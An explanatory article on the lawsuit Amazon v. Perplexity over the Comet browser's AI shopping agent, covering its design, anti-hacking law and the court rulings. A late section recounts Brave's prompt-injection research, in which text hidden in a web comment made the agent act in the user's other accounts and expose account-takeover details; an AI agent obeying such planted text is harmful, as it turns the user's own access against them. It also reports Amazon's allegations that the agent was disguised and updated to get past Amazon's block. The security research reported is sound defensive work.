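# Amazon's court order against Perplexity's AI shopping agent, and its reversal

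## The companies, the shopping agent and the anti-hacking laws

*Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* is a US federal lawsuit over an AI shopping agent, software that finds, compares and buys products on websites at a user's instruction. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco ordered the startup Perplexity to keep the agent in its Comet web browser out of Amazon customers' accounts. The order never took effect because the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit put it on hold the following week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). On 4 August the appeals court vacated (cancelled) the order, holding that the shopper, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. It sent the case back to the district court, as Rijo reported in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's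 AI shopping agent* (2026).

### The companies and the product

Amazon runs the world's largest online marketplace, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Its lawyers refer to its shopping websites collectively as the "Amazon Store". Customers who open an account there accept Amazon's terms of service, the Conditions of Use, which include rules for AI agents.

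Perplexity is a San Francisco company best known for its AI search engine. In February 2025 it announced plans for a browser, Comet. By the end of October, Perplexity had stopped limiting who could use the browser, according to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter sent on Amazon's behalf to Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas. Amazon sued on 4 November, according to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026).

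Comet is a web browser that runs on the user's own device. Perplexity built it on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, according to Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical commentary by a former employee of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Comet's distinguishing feature is an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can carry out tasks on websites when the user asks. Amazon objects to the Assistant, which is not in use when someone types addresses and clicks links by hand in Comet.

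The two sides define this product differently. In Kaba's letter, "Comet AI" covers Perplexity's agents however the company deploys them, including in the Assistant's sidebar and on Perplexity's website. McSherry, Noble and Crocker (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, split the product into three parts: the browser on the user's computer; the Assistant, which operates only inside that browser; and Perplexity's AI systems, which run on the company's servers. They filed this amicus brief, a written argument from groups that are not parties to the case, in support of Perplexity for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, together with Mozilla and three other groups. The division matters because both anti-hacking laws in the case concern access to a computer, and only one of the three parts exchanges data with Amazon's computers.

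### How the Assistant buys something

Amazon's lawyer gave the appeals court the example of a shopper, already logged in to Amazon, who tells the Assistant to buy a 12-pack of some product. Under the account of the system that the court accepted, the purchase goes as follows.

1. **Shopper's device to Perplexity.** The shopper types the instruction into Comet. The Assistant passes it to Perplexity's servers, where the AI model that interprets it runs.
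2. **Shopper's device to Amazon, and back.** The browser requests a page from Amazon's server, receives it and displays it on the shopper's screen.
3. **Shopper's device to Perplexity.** The Assistant takes screenshots of what the browser is displaying and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
4. **Perplexity to shopper's device.** The servers work out the next action and return an instruction for navigating the site.
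5. **Shopper's device to Amazon.** The browser carries out the instruction in the logged-in account. It follows a link, fills in a field or presses a button, through the same controls that a person would use. Where that calls for a new page, the browser requests it from Amazon, and the process resumes at step 3 until the order has gone through.

At no step do Perplexity's servers contact Amazon's. Everything that passes between the two companies goes through the shopper's computer.

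The login works the same way. When a customer signs in, Amazon's server generates a cookie, a string of characters unique to that customer, and the browser stores it on the device. The browser sends the cookie back with each later request, so Amazon can recognise the customer without asking for the password again. McSherry and colleagues stressed that Chrome and Firefox work this way too, and that Comet keeps the Amazon password on the user's device and never transmits it to Perplexity. The Assistant doesn't need to see the cookie, because it works inside the browser that holds it. The requests it triggers therefore reach Amazon from the customer's machine, with the customer's credentials. Educated Guesswork explained that an agent that shares all of this with the browser is "basically the user" from the website's side, and must be to complete a transaction.

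Perplexity can receive information from a shopper's Amazon account even though its servers never contact Amazon's. McSherry and colleagues wrote that "limited information" about the displayed page goes to Perplexity, along with any browsing history that might be relevant. A screenshot, though, contains whatever is on the screen. If the Assistant opens a page of past orders because the shopper asked about one, the brief's description allows for those details to appear in the browser and for information about the page to be sent to Perplexity. Educated Guesswork noted that when an AI model runs on its maker's servers, most or all of what the agent sees generally goes there for processing.

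The appeals court wrote that the EFF brief, which gives this account, "articulates the nature of the system most clearly", and found the description consistent with how both companies had characterised their systems. But the brief came from Perplexity's supporters, the court was working from an early record before any trial, and Amazon now disputes the account. In an amended complaint of September 2026, Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted, as Constantin reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

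The arrangement is also a design choice. The Assistant depends on the user's direction and on instructions that come back from Perplexity. Educated Guesswork observed that Perplexity could in principle ship a smaller AI model inside the browser and do all the processing on the user's machine, and the shopper would notice little difference. It also noted that a browser that accepts commands from its maker's servers could carry out commands unrelated to the user's request, and the traffic would still come from the user's computer. It did not suggest that Perplexity does this. It argued that the route of the traffic is weak evidence of who is directing it, which is awkward for any legal rule based on the route.

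### User-agent strings and pages behind a password

If the Assistant's requests look like the customer's, Amazon can tell them apart most easily when the software identifies itself. Software usually does this by sending the website a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser or bot. The developer decides what the string contains, and the website has no direct way to verify it.

Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves, for instance through a user-agent string, and to stay within the public parts of the site, according to *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a note on the March order by the law firm Cooley. Comet sends the same string as Google Chrome. In November 2025 Amazon alleged that Perplexity was in this way passing its agent off as a human customer using Chrome, and that Amazon could not tell the two apart. The law firm Ropes &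 Gray wrote that Perplexity declined to adopt a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent.

Browsers commonly use borrowed strings, a practice that predates AI. Many websites search the string for a familiar name and withhold features from browsers they do not recognise, so the makers of new browsers include the names of old ones. Chrome's string also contains the names Mozilla, AppleWebKit and Safari. Vivaldi, another browser built on Chromium, mostly sends Chrome's string unaltered, and Brave often does something similar. Educated Guesswork gave these examples to show that Comet's choice is ordinary, and added that the whole purpose of an agentic browser is to act on a site as a person would.

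This argument is a persuasive defence of the browser, but it is a weaker answer to Amazon's complaint about the agent, because a person who uses Vivaldi still does the clicking. An accurate browser name would not resolve that complaint either. People also shop by hand in Comet, so a string containing "Comet" would not show Amazon whether a person or the Assistant had pressed the button. Amazon wants a signal that identifies the agent's activity, and any site that receives that signal can use it to block the agent.

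The second distinction in Amazon's terms, between public pages and pages behind a password, has a longer history in US hacking law. Most of Amazon's pages are public, and anyone can view a product listing without an account. Past purchases, payment details and the checkout are behind a password. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a dispute over automated copying of LinkedIn profiles, the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data is not access "without authorization". Under that decision, an agent that only searched and compared listings would be fairly safe legally, but an agent has to enter a password-protected account to buy anything.

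Chesney wrote that Amazon had given "strong evidence" that Perplexity used Comet to enter customers' password-protected accounts with their permission but not Amazon's, CyberScoop reported. One of the main disputes in the case became whether the customer's permission is enough.

### The two statutes

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, and under California's counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). The CFAA dates from 1986 and grew out of a 1984 law that Congress passed after a series of computer break-ins. McSherry and colleagues wrote that lawmakers had the film *WarGames* in mind, in which a teenager breaks into a military supercomputer and nearly starts a nuclear war. A 1984 House committee report described the film as a realistic picture of what a personal computer could do.

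Amazon's complaint also accused Perplexity of computer fraud under a separate paragraph of the federal law, but Amazon based its request for an injunction on one provision from each statute, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini noted. The table lists what each provision requires, following the text of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* and the California Penal Code's *Section 502* (2024).

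| | CFAA, § 1030(a)(2)(C) | CDAFA, § 502(c)(7) |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Intentional | Knowing |
| Act | Accessing a computer | Accessing a computer, or causing access to it |
| Permission | Without authorization, or beyond its limits | Without permission |
| Result | The person obtains information from a protected computer | No such requirement |
| Loss needed for a civil suit | At least $5,000 in one year (the route Amazon used) | Some damage or loss, with no minimum |
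| Time limit for a civil suit | Two years | Three years |
| Criminal penalty, first offence | Up to one year in prison, a fine or both; up to five years in prison in aggravated cases | A fine of up to $1,000 if no injury results; up to three years in prison if the victim's costs exceed $5,000 |

Amazon had little trouble meeting two of the federal elements. A "protected computer" includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which covers a retailer's web servers. "Loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, so Amazon did not have to prove that the Assistant had broken anything or driven away sales. Chesney accepted evidence that Amazon employees had spent significant time investigating and responding, according to The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit*.

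The harder elements are access and authorization, which the CFAA does not define. Courts look to *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) for the meaning of "access", which the Supreme Court took to mean entering a computer system or a particular part of one. The same decision narrowed "exceeds authorized access" to taking information from an off-limits part of a computer that one has permission to use, such as a restricted folder or database, so looking at permitted information for an improper purpose does not count. The statute does not specify whether software has authorization when an account holder has allowed it but the owner of the servers has refused, as happened in this case.

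California's statute is worded more broadly. It defines "access" to include instructing a computer, causing input to it and communicating with it, as well as gaining entry, and paragraph (7) covers a person who "causes" the access. This wording seems to fit a company whose servers send instructions through someone else's browser better. But the appeals court held that Amazon's two claims "rise and fall together", for reasons that depend on who is behind the access. Paragraph (6) applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission helps to provide a means of unlawful access, which is closer to what a toolmaker does, but Amazon's motion relied on (7).

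Both laws are criminal statutes that also allow private lawsuits. Amazon's case is civil, so Perplexity does not face the prison terms in the table. Those penalties still affect the outcome, because the same wording determines whether Amazon can sue and whether a prosecutor can bring charges. A judge who reads "access" broadly to help a retailer also broadens a federal crime. Under the rule of lenity, courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour, and the Ninth Circuit applied that principle here even though nobody faced prosecution. The worry extended to customers, because if the Assistant's entry into an account is unlawful, a shopper who told it to go there may have helped to commit the offence.

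### The test for a preliminary injunction

Chesney's order was a preliminary injunction, which restrains a party while the lawsuit is still undecided. Because a court grants it before any trial, the plaintiff must first make a case on four points.

The plaintiff must be likely to succeed on the merits, which for Amazon meant on at least one of its two statutory claims. It must also be likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, meaning harm that money awarded later could not compensate for. The court then weighs the hardship the order would cause the defendant against the hardship the plaintiff would suffer without it. Finally, the court considers whether an injunction would serve the public interest.

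Chesney found that Amazon had met all four requirements for an injunction, according to MLex's *Amazon wins injunction against Perplexity AI in US litigation* (2026). These requirements overlap. To find irreparable harm, she relied on earlier decisions that had treated continuing unauthorized access to a computer system as irreparable in itself. On that reasoning, showing a probable violation largely establishes irreparable harm too, so a plaintiff who fails to show the violation fails on both requirements. In August the appeals judges found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under either statute and that the remaining factors also favoured Perplexity, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) set out.

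A ruling on likelihood of success is a prediction based on an early record. Neither court has finally decided whether Perplexity broke the CFAA or the CDAFA, and new evidence about how the Assistant works could change the prediction.

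## From Amazon's first objection to the lawsuit of November 2025

### The agreement of November 2024

The dispute began about a year before the lawsuit, over an earlier Perplexity feature called "Buy with Pro", which let paying subscribers order goods from Amazon through Perplexity. Amazon contacted the company about it on 19 November 2024, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, an account of the complaint.

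Perplexity was placing these orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed, some of which had Prime, Amazon's paid membership programme. Kaba, Amazon's lawyer, wrote that this broke the Prime terms and could make returns difficult, because customers would have to send goods back through an account that was not theirs. According to Kaba, Perplexity agreed to end the practice and to keep AI agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had settled terms.

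SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025) reported more briefly that Amazon asked Perplexity to stop using agents, and that Perplexity agreed but started again when it released Comet. Comet broke the promise if Perplexity had agreed to keep AI agents of every kind off Amazon, as Kaba wrote, but not if it had agreed only to stop buying through its own accounts. The published details of the agreement come from Amazon's side.

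Comet did away with the shared accounts because its Assistant shops in the user's own account. This also changed the legal position. Perplexity held the accounts in 2024, so it was an Amazon customer bound by Amazon's terms, whereas in 2025 it supplied software to shoppers who were themselves the customers.

### Comet's release and the block of August 2025

Perplexity released Comet on 9 July 2025, at first only to subscribers of its $200-a-month Max plan. The company had bought a browser maker, Sidekick, and put nearly 100 engineers, researchers and other specialists on the project, its largest team ever, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026), a report on Perplexity's later appeal brief. Amazon had told Perplexity before the release that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to interact with the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026),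 which cites the appeals court's opinion. Perplexity therefore knew that Amazon objected when the purchases resumed, whatever it had promised in 2024.

Amazon noticed the Assistant's activity in its store that summer. On 4 August it told Dmitry Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, that all agents had to act transparently and that Perplexity was not allowed to deploy the Assistant in the store. Amazon alleged that Shevelenko replied that Comet was not "agentic", which was false and at odds with Perplexity's own marketing. That answer, if Shevelenko gave it, would have meant that Amazon's rules for agents did not apply to Comet.

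On 19 August Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep the Assistant out of customers' private accounts. Perplexity released a new version of Comet on 20 August, and within 24 hours of the barrier going up the Assistant could enter the accounts again. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had written the update to get around the barrier. The timing supports that allegation, but only circumstantially.

Amazon's representatives then raised the matter with Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, on 12 September and again on 29 September. By Amazon's account, Srinivas did not deny that the Assistant was using the store without identifying itself, and gave no legitimate reason for it. On 2 October, Perplexity made Comet, which had cost $200 a month in August, free to everyone. Millions of people had joined the waiting list by then, PPC Land reported, so Comet now had a potentially very large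 user base.

### The letter of 31 October

Kaba sent the cease-and-desist letter on Friday 31 October and gave Perplexity until 5 p.m. Pacific time on the following Monday to confirm that it would comply. Kaba's main demands were that Perplexity stop evading Amazon's technical measures and openly identify its agent whenever the agent operated in the store. Kaba also told Perplexity to preserve any documents about Amazon or the agent, a usual step before a lawsuit.

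Besides making demands, the letter served a legal purpose. Kaba cited *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable under the CFAA for continuing to enter Facebook's computers after Facebook had tried to block it and had sent a cease-and-desist letter. By the end of October, Amazon had taken both steps against Perplexity. After the letter, Perplexity could hardly argue that it had misunderstood Amazon's position, but it could still argue that Amazon's permission was not the kind that mattered under the CFAA, or that Perplexity itself was not entering Amazon's computers.

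### What Amazon's terms required of agents

Kaba's letter relied on the "Agent Terms" in Amazon's Conditions of Use. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded the wording as it stood in 2026. Under that version, an agent using any Amazon service must identify itself at all times by including "Agent/" and its own name in the user-agent string of every request. Amazon gives the example "Agent/AmazonAgent". An agent must not conceal what it is or use any Amazon service that Amazon has asked it not to use.

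Amazon has revised the document, so the wording in force in autumn 2025 may have differed. But Kaba's letter shows that Amazon was already claiming the power to make agents identify themselves and to have its decisions about them respected.

Perplexity had little to gain by complying with the two requirements. Identifying its agent would not have given the agent a right to shop, because Amazon could then tell it to leave. The terms also limited agents to the public parts of the site, as Cooley noted, so even an identified Assistant could not have bought anything without a separate agreement with Amazon. Kaba wrote that Amazon welcomed talks with AI companies, but Perplexity would have entered any talks without the right to have its agent shop on the site.

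Amazon could also draw on older clauses. Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* pointed to a ban on robots and similar "data gathering and extraction tools", and to another on using account information for the benefit of a third party. Engadget thought Comet could violate both, depending on how one defines the terms. Neither clause fits well, because the Assistant mainly carries out errands rather than collecting data, and it uses the account for the account holder. Amazon's better argument under the second clause would be that Perplexity also receives information about the displayed page.

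A harder problem for Amazon was that Perplexity had never accepted its terms in connection with Comet. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), dated 30 May 2025, bind the person who uses Amazon's services, along with household members and anyone else who uses a service under that person's account. Amazon later acknowledged that Perplexity was not a party to the terms, according to the appeal brief that PPC Land described. Suing for breach of contract would most naturally have meant suing customers, while the anti-hacking laws offered a way to sue the company that made the software.

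Educated Guesswork objected on principle to suing the software's maker rather than its users. Amazon's argument assumes that a website can use its terms of service to dictate what software its visitors run, and that the software's maker is answerable when a visitor breaks those terms. Neither assumption depends on AI, so the same argument would let a news site forbid ad blockers in its terms, block the browser Brave because it has one built in, and then sue Brave for sending a user-agent string that doesn't identify it. Educated Guesswork conceded that suing the maker is more practical for sites than pursuing customers one by one.

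The ad-blocker example is a fair test of how far Amazon's reasoning extends, and it should worry browser makers. The comparison is imperfect, though, because an ad blocker mostly changes what the user sees, while the Assistant acts inside the user's account and can place an order that Amazon has to ship and perhaps take back. A retailer has a stronger interest in knowing who or what is placing its orders than a news site has in how its pages look on a reader's screen.

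### The dispute over Comet's identity

Amazon and Perplexity agree that Comet's user-agent string is much the same as Chrome's. Amazon alleged that Perplexity chose the string deliberately to disguise the agent. Perplexity answered in its appeal brief that Comet's string is substantially the same as those of other Chromium-based browsers, including Microsoft Edge, Brave and Opera, and that no law requires it to send any particular string.

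Amazon alleged that other browsers with AI agents send a distinctive string that distinguishes the agent's requests from those a person makes by hand, and that this is the industry standard. If that is accurate, Perplexity could have marked the Assistant's requests without changing how Comet identified itself the rest of the time. PPC Land's account of the complaint does not name the other browsers, so it is hard to judge how common the practice was in 2025.

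Amazon's own chronology qualifies its claim that it could not tell the Assistant from a human customer. Amazon found the agent's traffic by early August and had built a barrier against it by 19 August, so it could recognise the Assistant for at least a short time. But according to the complaint, numerous software engineers and other skilled staff had to spend significant time analysing network traffic and browser data to work out the agent's "fingerprint", the combination of technical traits that set it apart from ordinary customers. Kaba wrote that Amazon had to repeat this kind of work after Perplexity got past its measures, and that none of it would have been necessary if the agent had identified itself truthfully in its user-agent string.

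That staff time also counted towards the loss that Amazon had to show under the CFAA. On Amazon's theory, Perplexity's refusal to identify the agent was part of the wrongdoing and also caused the expense that allowed Amazon to sue.

Each side also explained why the one line of text mattered. Kaba wrote that transparency lets a service provider monitor agents and restrict conduct that harms its customers. Perplexity wrote in its brief that Amazon wanted to identify the Assistant in order to block it and make customers look at advertisements. The two accounts differ mainly over Amazon's motive for keeping an agent out.

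### The complaint of 4 November 2025

Perplexity did not give Amazon the assurance it wanted, and Amazon sued on 4 November, the day after the deadline. It filed the complaint in the San Francisco division of the federal district court for the Northern District of California, as case number 3:25-cv-09514. According to The Fashion Law, it also asked that day for a preliminary injunction to keep Perplexity out of Amazon's protected computers during the case. PPC Land described the suit as Amazon's first against an AI company over autonomous shopping agents.

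Amazon's lawyers framed the case as trespass. In the complaint's opening paragraphs, reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025), they compared Perplexity to any other intruder and wrote that using "code rather than a lockpick" did not make the entry lawful. They said Amazon had a straightforward request, that Perplexity be open about its agent and respect Amazon's right to limit what the agent does in private accounts.

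Amazon made two claims under the federal CFAA and one under California's CDAFA. In the first CFAA claim, Amazon alleged that Perplexity had used unauthorized access to obtain private customer information, including account details, shopping history and billing information. The CDAFA claim covered much the same conduct.

The second federal claim was computer fraud, under paragraph (a)(4), which requires an intent to defraud and unauthorized access that furthered the fraud and obtained something of value. Educated Guesswork quoted Amazon's allegation that Perplexity hid what its agent was doing and sent Amazon concealed requests that "falsely represented themselves" as coming from authenticated, logged-in customers, in order to obtain data worth more than $5,000.

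The fraud claim is difficult to make because, according to the description the appeals court later accepted, the requests did come from a logged-in customer's browser. If anything was false, it was the impression that a person was clicking. Amazon would have to show that this impression was legally a deception and that Perplexity used it to obtain something of value.

Amazon asked for both a preliminary and a permanent injunction. Its proposed wording would have barred Perplexity from accessing Amazon's protected systems with AI agents, even if the agents identified themselves. It would also have barred Perplexity from "assisting, instructing, or providing a means for others" to do so, which covered a company that only supplies the software while its customers do the shopping. The request went further than Kaba's letter four days earlier, which had demanded mainly that the agent identify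 itself and that Perplexity stop evading Amazon's measures.

Amazon also asked the court to make Perplexity:

- destroy all the Amazon data it had unlawfully obtained;
- identify every Amazon account that Comet had accessed;
- certify under oath that it had complied with the court's orders;
- pay compensatory, statutory and punitive damages, along with legal fees and interest.

Amazon put its economic and technological damages at well over $260,000. That is more than fifty times the federal threshold but very little for a company of Amazon's size, which suggests that it cared mostly about the injunction. It supported its case with claims about data security, a worse shopping experience and the cost of filtering automated traffic out of its advertising figures.

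Most of the basic chronology seems undisputed. The allegations concern intent and conversations, including Perplexity's reasons for the string and the August update, the breadth of its 2024 promise, and what Shevelenko and Srinivas said in calls or messages, according to Amazon's account. No court had tested any of this when Amazon filed.

### The two public statements

Both companies made their case publicly on the same day. Perplexity responded to the letter of 31 October with a blog post, "Bullying is Not Innovation", which called the letter a legal threat. Amazon's "Statement about Perplexity" responded to that post, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). The statement did not explicitly mention a lawsuit.

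Perplexity's main argument was about permission. It said in a post, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*, that an AI assistant works for the user and has "exactly the same permissions you have". By this reasoning, if a customer may log in and buy batteries, so may the customer's assistant. Perplexity presented Amazon's letter as a threat to all internet users. In the post, also quoted in Semafor's *Perplexity cries ‘bully’ over Amazon’s legal threats* (2025), it called the letter a "bully tactic" and not a reasonable legal position.

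The post also argued that Amazon should welcome easier shopping because it means more sales and happier customers. Perplexity claimed that Amazon resisted because it would rather show people advertisements and sponsored results. The post quoted Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who had recently told investors that the company's advertising brought advertisers a "very unusual" return on their spending.

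Amazon wrote that apps offering to buy things for customers from other companies should operate openly and "respect service provider decisions whether or not to participate". As examples, it cited how food-delivery apps deal with restaurants, delivery services with the shops they buy from, and online travel agencies with airlines. Amazon said that Comet had the same obligations, and that it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to remove Amazon from Comet, particularly because Comet gave customers a "significantly degraded" shopping and service experience.

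Amazon's comparison fits Buy with Pro, which Perplexity had already withdrawn, better than it fits Comet. Like a travel agency, Buy with Pro stood between the customer and the seller and placed the order itself. With Comet, the order comes from the customer's own account, so Amazon still deals directly with the customer. That makes the Assistant look less like a delivery app and more like a helper whom the customer has allowed to use the computer. This difference weakens Amazon's point about participation more than its point about openness, because a seller that deals directly with a buyer can still reasonably want to know that software is placing the order.

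Perplexity's position has a weakness, because if the Assistant has exactly its user's permissions, it also has its user's limits. Every Amazon customer has accepted the Conditions of Use, which Amazon says forbid unidentified agents. On that view, customers cannot give the Assistant a freedom they have given up themselves. Perplexity could reply that breaking a website's terms is a contract matter between Amazon and its customer and doesn't make the customer's software a hacking tool. The courts addressed that distinction, though the post did not need to.

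## The harms Amazon claimed: customer data, advertising and the shopping experience

To get a preliminary injunction, Amazon had to show that it would probably suffer irreparable harm and that Perplexity had probably broken the law. Amazon's lawyers argued that the Assistant put customers' private data at risk, made extra work for Amazon's advertising systems and gave shoppers a worse experience, which they would blame on Amazon. Perplexity replied that Amazon had no evidence of harm and was really protecting its advertising income.

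### Private account pages on Perplexity's servers

Both companies accept that Perplexity receives screenshots of the page a shopper has open. Amazon alleged that these transfers included private account information and worsened its data-security concerns, according to *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (2026), a law firm's alert on the case by Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues. Chesney accepted the factual part of this claim, writing that private account information "is transmitted to Perplexity's servers" so that Perplexity can carry out the user's tasks, according to Courthouse News' *Amazon wins block against AI-powered shopping assistant*.

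Kaba had focused on Perplexity's Terms of Use and Privacy Notice, which in Kaba's reading gave the company broad rights to collect passwords, security keys, payment methods and shopping histories from people using Amazon or other sites, and disclaimed responsibility for keeping that data secure.

Perplexity responded in its April 2026 appeal brief, summarised by PPC Land (2026), that the Assistant sends it either an encrypted screenshot or an HTML snapshot, which is a copy of the code behind the page. It said it uses these only to complete the task and, when necessary, to find software errors, and that its systems delete them automatically within 30 days. According to the brief, the Assistant cannot log in to Amazon by itself and needs further manual authorization before it buys anything. Perplexity compared what it receives to what a person would see by looking over the user's shoulder.

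Both accounts can be true. Kaba described the most that Perplexity's terms permit, while the brief described the company's current practice, which it could change without asking Amazon. The comparison with a person at the user's shoulder is also incomplete, because that person doesn't keep pictures of the screen for up to a month. A breach of Perplexity's servers could expose addresses and past orders from accounts the Assistant had recently visited.

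The transfer of these details is hard to call an injury to Amazon in itself, because they belong to the customer, who switched the Assistant on. Amazon's better argument is that customers might blame it for a leak that it could not see or prevent.

### Hidden instructions in web pages

Kaba also cited press reports that attackers could make Comet's AI act against its user. The best-documented weakness is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page and an AI model that reads the page follows them as if they came from the user. Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Agentic Browser Security* in August 2025 that Comet was vulnerable to it. Both worked for Brave, a rival browser maker that was building its own agent.

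They found that when a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet passed part of the page to the AI model without separating the user's request from the page's text. In their demonstration, the user only asked for a summary, but text hidden in a social media comment led the Assistant to act in other accounts where the user was logged in, including email, and to reveal enough information for an attacker to take over the user's Perplexity account. Browsers have long-standing protections that stop one website from accessing another, but these don't help when the software giving the commands has all of the user's privileges.

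Perplexity's repairs took several attempts:

- Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity put in a first fix two days later.
- Brave retested on 28 July and found the fix incomplete.
- On 13 August the flaw appeared to be closed, and Brave published its findings a week later.
- Further testing after publication showed that Perplexity had still not fully dealt with this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again.

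Perplexity's head of communications said the company had worked directly with Brave to fix the vulnerability, according to PPC Land. In October, Brave described new attacks that hid instructions in screenshots, which the Assistant partly relies on to read Amazon's pages. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted on 21 October that Brave's post left it unclear whether the makers of the affected browsers had fixed the new flaws. Willison was sceptical of all browser agents, including Comet.

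Brave competes with Perplexity, but that is a weak reason to doubt its finding, because Brave notified Perplexity and published a working demonstration. In its privacy defence, Perplexity told the appeals court that the Assistant never sends the company more than the user can see in the browser window. In Brave's test, however, the Assistant processed text that the page had hidden from the user. Perplexity may have changed how Comet handles pages between August 2025 and the April 2026 brief, but the version Brave tested does not fit the description Perplexity gave the court.

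None of this shows that an attacker ever used Comet to steal from an Amazon customer. Brave's demonstration involved an email account and a Perplexity account, and Perplexity pointed out in its brief that Amazon had produced no evidence that any customer had trouble with the Assistant. The risk to Amazon accounts comes from the design, which lets the agent act in every account where the user is logged in. Amazon's product pages also carry customer reviews, and Chaikin and Sahib showed that an attacker can hide instructions in text written by strangers.

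Amazon said that Perplexity made the danger worse by disguising the agent, because Amazon could not manage a risk that it could not identify. This is partly right, since a retailer that knows an agent is placing an order can ask the customer to confirm again or refuse the order. But an accurate user-agent string would not stop an agent from obeying hidden text. Nearly all the remedies that Chaikin and Sahib proposed are for the browser maker to carry out: keeping the user's request separate from page content, checking each action against that request, and making the user confirm sensitive steps. Perplexity says it already requires confirmation for purchases.

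### What Amazon alleged about advertising

Amazon raised advertising in its complaint, four days after Kaba's letter of 31 October, which had not mentioned it. In the passages that PPC Land quoted, Amazon's claim is fairly narrow. Advertisers pay for people to see their ads, and Amazon bills them for valid impressions (an impression is one showing of an ad), but automated agents also generate impressions. Amazon said it had to spend engineering effort to "detect and filter out these non-human impressions" before billing, and to develop new detection methods to meet its obligations to advertisers.

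That claim concerns the cost of sorting traffic, not lost advertising income. PPC Land went further in its own commentary, writing that the Assistant does not display sponsored products and so threatens the revenue they bring in. This fits poorly with the complaint, because if the ads never loaded, Amazon would have no impressions to filter out.

The cost of sorting and the loss of income are connected, though. Amazon cannot charge for an impression it has filtered out, so if the shopper would otherwise have browsed by hand, Amazon loses that income as well as the engineers' time. A user-agent string that identified the agent would remove much of the sorting cost, but the ads would still have no human viewer. The cost of sorting cannot by itself justify the injunction Amazon requested, which would have covered even agents that identified themselves.

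Perplexity wrote in its appeal brief that the only harm Amazon had articulated when it sought the injunction was fewer human visits and therefore fewer opportunities to advertise. "Only" is an exaggeration, since Amazon had also raised security and the shopping experience. According to PPC Land, the district court had dismissed lost impressions as potential lost business.

In the district court, Perplexity repeated its blog post's charge about Amazon's motive. It added that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see advertising and cannot be persuaded to buy more, and that Amazon's concern for customers' data was a pretext. According to Yona's *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*, Amazon disputes this and says its concern was a degraded shopping experience.

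### How much advertising income is at stake

Amazon sold $68.6 billion of advertising in 2025, 22% more than the year before. The table compares that revenue with the operating income of Amazon's two retail segments, North America and International, which include the advertising business. The figures come from *Segment Information*, part of Amazon's annual accounts; the percentages and combined retail figures are calculated from them.

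| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | $46.9 billion | $56.2 billion | $68.6 billion |
| Advertising as a share of Amazon's total sales | 8.2% | 8.8% | 9.6% |
| Operating income of the two retail segments | $12.2 billion | $28.8 billion | $34.4 billion |

In 2025 Amazon's advertising revenue was about twice the operating income of its whole retail business. Amazon does not disclose the cost of selling ads, so the table doesn't show how much of that income comes from them. But unless those costs are very high, the retail business would make far less money without ads, which makes Perplexity's accusation plausible.

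The figures don't show that the Assistant has cost Amazon anything. They include display and video advertising as well as sponsored listings, and Amazon doesn't say how much it earns from ads in its own store. Marketing Dive, a trade news site, reported that sponsored listings in the store still account for most of the ad business.

Comet's arrival had no visible effect on Amazon's total advertising revenue either. Excluding currency effects, that revenue grew by 22% in each quarter from Comet's release to March 2026 and by 26% in the next quarter, as Rijo reported in *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11% after Prime Day moves* (2026). Growth then fell to 12% in the third quarter. Amazon attributed the slowdown mainly to having moved Prime Day, its annual sale, from July to June, so it should not be linked to Perplexity's successful appeal in the same quarter.

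It is much less clear how many visits come from agents. Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October 2025 that search engines supplied a very small part of Amazon's referral traffic and that outside agents were "a very small subset of that", CX Dive reported. Referral traffic means visits that begin with a click on another site. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks more of OpenAI’s ChatGPT web crawlers* (2025) put referral clicks at less than 5% of all visits in its discussion of Walmart and other large retailers.

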